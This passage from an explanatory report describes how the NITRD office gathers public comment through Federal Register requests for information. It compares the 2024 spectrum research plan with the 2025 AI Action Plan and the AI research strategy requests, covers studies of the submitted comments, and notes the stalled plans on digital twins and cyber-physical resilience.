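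There is a good case for keeping coordination voluntary. Congress funds each agency for its own mission, so a coordinator that could move funds would take decisions away from both Congress and the agencies. Agency staff may also discuss unfinished plans more freely with an office that cannot use those plans to cut their budgets. A legal mandate would not guarantee resources, either. The National AI Initiative Office is established in statute, unlike the NITRD office, yet Blevins and Roan report that it had no budget and, for most of its existence, only three full-time staff on detail.

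In the 2026 request, the Energy Department proposed to cut its spending on networked physical systems, which include power grids and medical devices, from $64.8 million to $9.9 million, and NSF proposed to cut its own from $129.9 million to $37.0 million. The Subcommittee could have warned both agencies about the combined effect, but neither it nor the office could have moved money from another agency to make up the loss.

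## How the office gathers public comment: the spectrum and AI requests

The office often asks the public for advice before federal officials write a research plan. It does this by publishing a request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) lists five such requests from 2024 and 2025. The three in 2024 concerned wireless spectrum, digital twins and the resilience of cyber-physical systems, and both requests in 2025 concerned AI. Only the spectrum request and the first AI request are known to have led to a finished plan.

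### How a request works

A request usually goes through these steps:

1. A president, a White House strategy or a law calls for a plan. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, for example, requires agencies to update their cybersecurity research plan every four years, so the office asked for comments on an update in February 2023.
2. OSTP assigns the work, in some cases to one of the NITRD working groups.
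3. The office publishes the notice "on behalf of" OSTP, and NSF formally submits it to the Federal Register.
4. People and organizations send in comments, usually within about a month. The office collects them and posts them on NITRD's website.
5. Agency experts or White House staff write the plan.

NSF's name on the notices can mislead people. In February 2024, the news site FedScoop corrected an article that had described NSF as working with the Program on the spectrum request (Nihill, 2024). According to the correction, the notice and a spokesperson had both overstated NSF's role.

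For the spectrum plan and the AI research strategy, the office limited each response to ten pages and each person or institution to one response. Respondents also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse their text in the plan "without attribution". This makes a comment's influence hard to trace, because the finished plan could include uncredited sentences from a company's submission.

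A request for information is not rulemaking. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that agencies proposing a binding regulation must generally invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. That duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act and does not extend to a research plan, which binds nobody outside the government and often nobody inside it. No one has to answer the comments, and in the spectrum notice the working group promised to consider submissions but said it "will not provide responses" to them.

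Even in rulemaking, an agency may respond to public comments without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In that study, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

The table compares the spectrum request with the two AI requests.

| | Spectrum research plan | AI Action Plan | AI research strategy |
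|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | National Spectrum Strategy, November 2023 | Executive order, January 2025 | Decision to rewrite the 2023 strategy |
| Notice published | February 20, 2024 | February 6, 2025 | April 29, 2025 |
| Comments due | March 21, 2024 | March 15, 2025 | May 29, 2025 |
| Responses posted | count not stated | 10,068 | 332 |
| Writers | Staff of eight agencies | OSTP | OSTP and the office, according to the notice |
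| Result | Plan published October 2024 | Plan published July 23, 2025 | No sign of publication by late August 2026 |

### The spectrum research plan

Phones, satellites, radar and other wireless systems share a limited range of radio frequencies called the spectrum. On November 13, 2023, President Biden issued a memorandum on spectrum policy, and the Commerce Department released the National Spectrum Strategy. The strategy directed the government, through OSTP, to develop a research plan. OSTP assigned the drafting to the NITRD working group on wireless spectrum.

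In NITRD's *Request for Information on the National Spectrum Research and Development Plan*, the working group asked which research areas should come first, how agencies could avoid duplicating each other's work, and which shared datasets and test facilities would speed up research. It also asked for "grand challenges" (research problems with a clear test of success) and for a definition of dynamic spectrum sharing, which the National Spectrum Strategy had made a central goal without defining.

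In April the office announced a public workshop where respondents and others could discuss the plan's possible contents with the working group members writing it (NITRD, 2024). NITRD's list of notices includes no such workshop for either AI plan.

OSTP published the finished plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Spectrum Research and Development Plan*, in October 2024. According to *An Update on Implementing the National Spectrum Strategy* (Goel and DiFrancisco, 2024), the working group's co-chairs, from NSF and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, led a writing team from eight agencies. DiFrancisco was one of the co-chairs. The plan lists 15 writers, none from the office. Mallory Hinks of the office, the contact for the February request, was the technical coordinator.

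The plan's main parts largely follow the request's outline: research areas, ways to speed up research, the organization of research, and a glossary. Grand challenges did not get a separate part. The working group had probably settled much of the structure before it saw any comments. The comments could have influenced what went into each part, but without replies or attribution it is hard to tell how much.

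In its plan, the National Science and Technology Council named ten top research topics, such as predicting interference between systems. It also recommended three aids to research and four organizational changes, including sending researchers to work temporarily at regulatory agencies. The plan "does not direct actions" or commit any money, so whether agencies act on it depends on their later budgets.

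The government intended to begin a 12-month revision of the plan in March 2025, according to the implementation plan for the National Spectrum Strategy. NITRD's news items, which ran to April 2026, do not include one.

### The AI Action Plan

President Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025 called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. It assigned the plan to the President's assistant for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security advisor. The office published its request for public comment two weeks after the order.

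The AI request was much broader than the one on spectrum. The office asked which policy actions the plan should include to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. The office therefore took the administration's goals as given, though many respondents objected.

OSTP had received 8,755 comments by March 21, six days after the deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). On April 24, OSTP released 10,068 responses through NITRD's website. The White House (2025) presented the "huge volume" of comments as a sign of Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

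OSTP then developed the plan, which the White House released on July 23. Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, was the primary staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan*. The office's only documented role in the plan was gathering the comments.

The plan does not have the force of law either, but agencies have acted on much of it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. As of August 27, 2026, the administration had produced the public documents or programs that seven of them called for and had partly carried out another 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public sources.

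### Whether the comments shaped the Action Plan

There is no public evidence that a particular comment changed the plan. OSTP published the responses, so others could study them, but it does not seem to have explained how it sorted or weighed them.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted all 10,068 responses in June 2025, before the plan came out. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to classify each response by type of respondent and by outlook on AI, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99 percent of the respondent types and about 85 percent of the outlooks. The researchers corrected some errors by hand and read 45 responses closely.

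They attributed 16 responses to large technology companies, 249 to smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 to "civil society". They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. Civil society here includes private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry, such as JPMorgan Chase. The technology companies mostly wanted light regulation, and many wanted federal rules that would override state laws. Civil society groups put more weight on safety, accountability and copyright.

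The respondents chose to write in, so the figures are a good guide to who took part and what they wanted, but they cannot show what the public as a whole thinks. Carvão and colleagues go too far in calling the responses a representative snapshot of American opinion.

Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the finished plan. They focused on about 755 comments from organizations, including companies, nonprofits, universities and state and local governments. They found the plan matched common requests for AI education and worker training, more data centers and energy, and closer cooperation between government and industry.

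In other areas, the plan went well beyond the comments. Only a few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority, but the administration put it near the top of its priorities. The plan also emphasized semiconductor manufacturing, export controls and military AI more than the comments had. It omitted three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and limits on high-risk uses of AI.

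The matches are weak evidence of influence. The administration had its own reasons to support data centers and energy production, and the plan cited executive orders Trump had already signed on education and training. Copyright is a better test of influence. According to the IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work, yet the plan does not mention copyright. Trump did address it in the speech announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not hold back innovation. The White House evidently knew about the issue, and the number of complaints did not change its position.

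*Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of three countries, makes a similar complaint about AI consultations in general. It argues that policymakers do not really listen to citizens' concerns about AI, and it attributes differences in who responded partly to how each government publicized and designed its consultation. Individuals made up 36 percent of respondents in the Australian consultation, compared with more than 90 percent for the Action Plan.

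Another concern is that companies could dominate these requests by supplying most of the technical information. Tran and colleagues checked for this in 2,664 of the longer comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests, using NITRD's website as one source. They found that business comments contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies do not seem to gain influence by citing more evidence than others, although they can also lobby officials directly.

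### The AI research strategy

In its second AI request, published in the Federal Register, the office asked how to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 strategy for government-funded AI research. It wanted to know what the government should fund over the next three to five years, especially where companies were unlikely to invest because the returns were too distant or uncertain. Its examples included the mathematical foundations of AI, hardware for approaches beyond deep learning, and the security and reliability of AI systems.

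The government's comment website received 350 responses, and NITRD posted 332 on June 11, 2025. NITRD described those it posted as "responsive" to the request, so staff probably left out some as off-topic or duplicates.

This was about 3 percent of the number of comments on the Action Plan. The subject was narrower, and people who had written in March had little reason to write again, because the office had promised to consider their Action Plan comments for the research strategy too. This saved respondents some work, but they had written those comments in response to a different question. Many of the comments were about copyright, which a research strategy can do little to settle.

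The strategy was supposed to align with the Action Plan, but comments closed eight weeks before the plan came out, so respondents had to guess what it would contain. The plan called for a new research strategy, according to the text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The American Institute of Physics reports that the plan also indicated some likely priorities, including better ways to interpret and control AI systems.

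Under the April notice, OSTP and the office were to develop the strategy together. This gave the office a larger formal role than it had in the spectrum plan, which agency staff wrote. No list of authors is public, so it is unclear who drafted the strategy.

The strategy had probably not come out by late August 2026, 15 months after comments closed. It is not among NITRD's notices, which were current to June 27, or its news items. The Wilson Center does not mention it in its written account of progress on the Action Plan through August 27. A week earlier, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, which may be this one. OSTP was still producing other strategies, and in August it published one that Congress had required on technology for national security.

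### The plans on digital twins and cyber-physical resilience

The office requested comments on digital twins in June 2024, for a plan due in mid to late 2025. In September 2024 it asked about the resilience of cyber-physical systems, such as power grids, for another plan due in 2025. Neither plan appears in NITRD's news items through April 2026, and there is no other sign that either was published.

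Work had begun on both subjects, and each still had its temporary committee in March 2025. No explanation for the delay is public, but the change of administration probably contributed. For example, the office had taken its definition of resilience for the cyber-physical request from the Biden administration's National Climate Resilience Framework, which the new White House was unlikely to want to build on.

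The rest of the Program's output shows the same break. NITRD announced new research strategies on big data and privacy in the last ten weeks of the Biden administration, but its news items for the following 15 months include no new strategies.

### Requests that OSTP ran itself

As of June 27, 2026, the newest request on NITRD's list was the one from April 2025. OSTP continued to ask for public comment without the office. In September 2025, according to the Wilson Center, it requested information for a review of federal regulations that hinder AI, as the Action Plan had recommended. OSTP also asked how federal policy could speed up scientific research and move discoveries into practical use, with comments due on December 26, apparently in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *OSTP Seeks Input to Accelerate US Scientific Innovation*.

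OSTP has not publicly explained why it ran these requests itself. Their focus on general policy rather than a computing research plan does not seem to explain it, because the AI Action Plan was also about general policy, and OSTP had used the office for that request seven months before the one on regulations. OSTP may have found it easier to do the work in-house because the office has had no publicly named director since June 2025.
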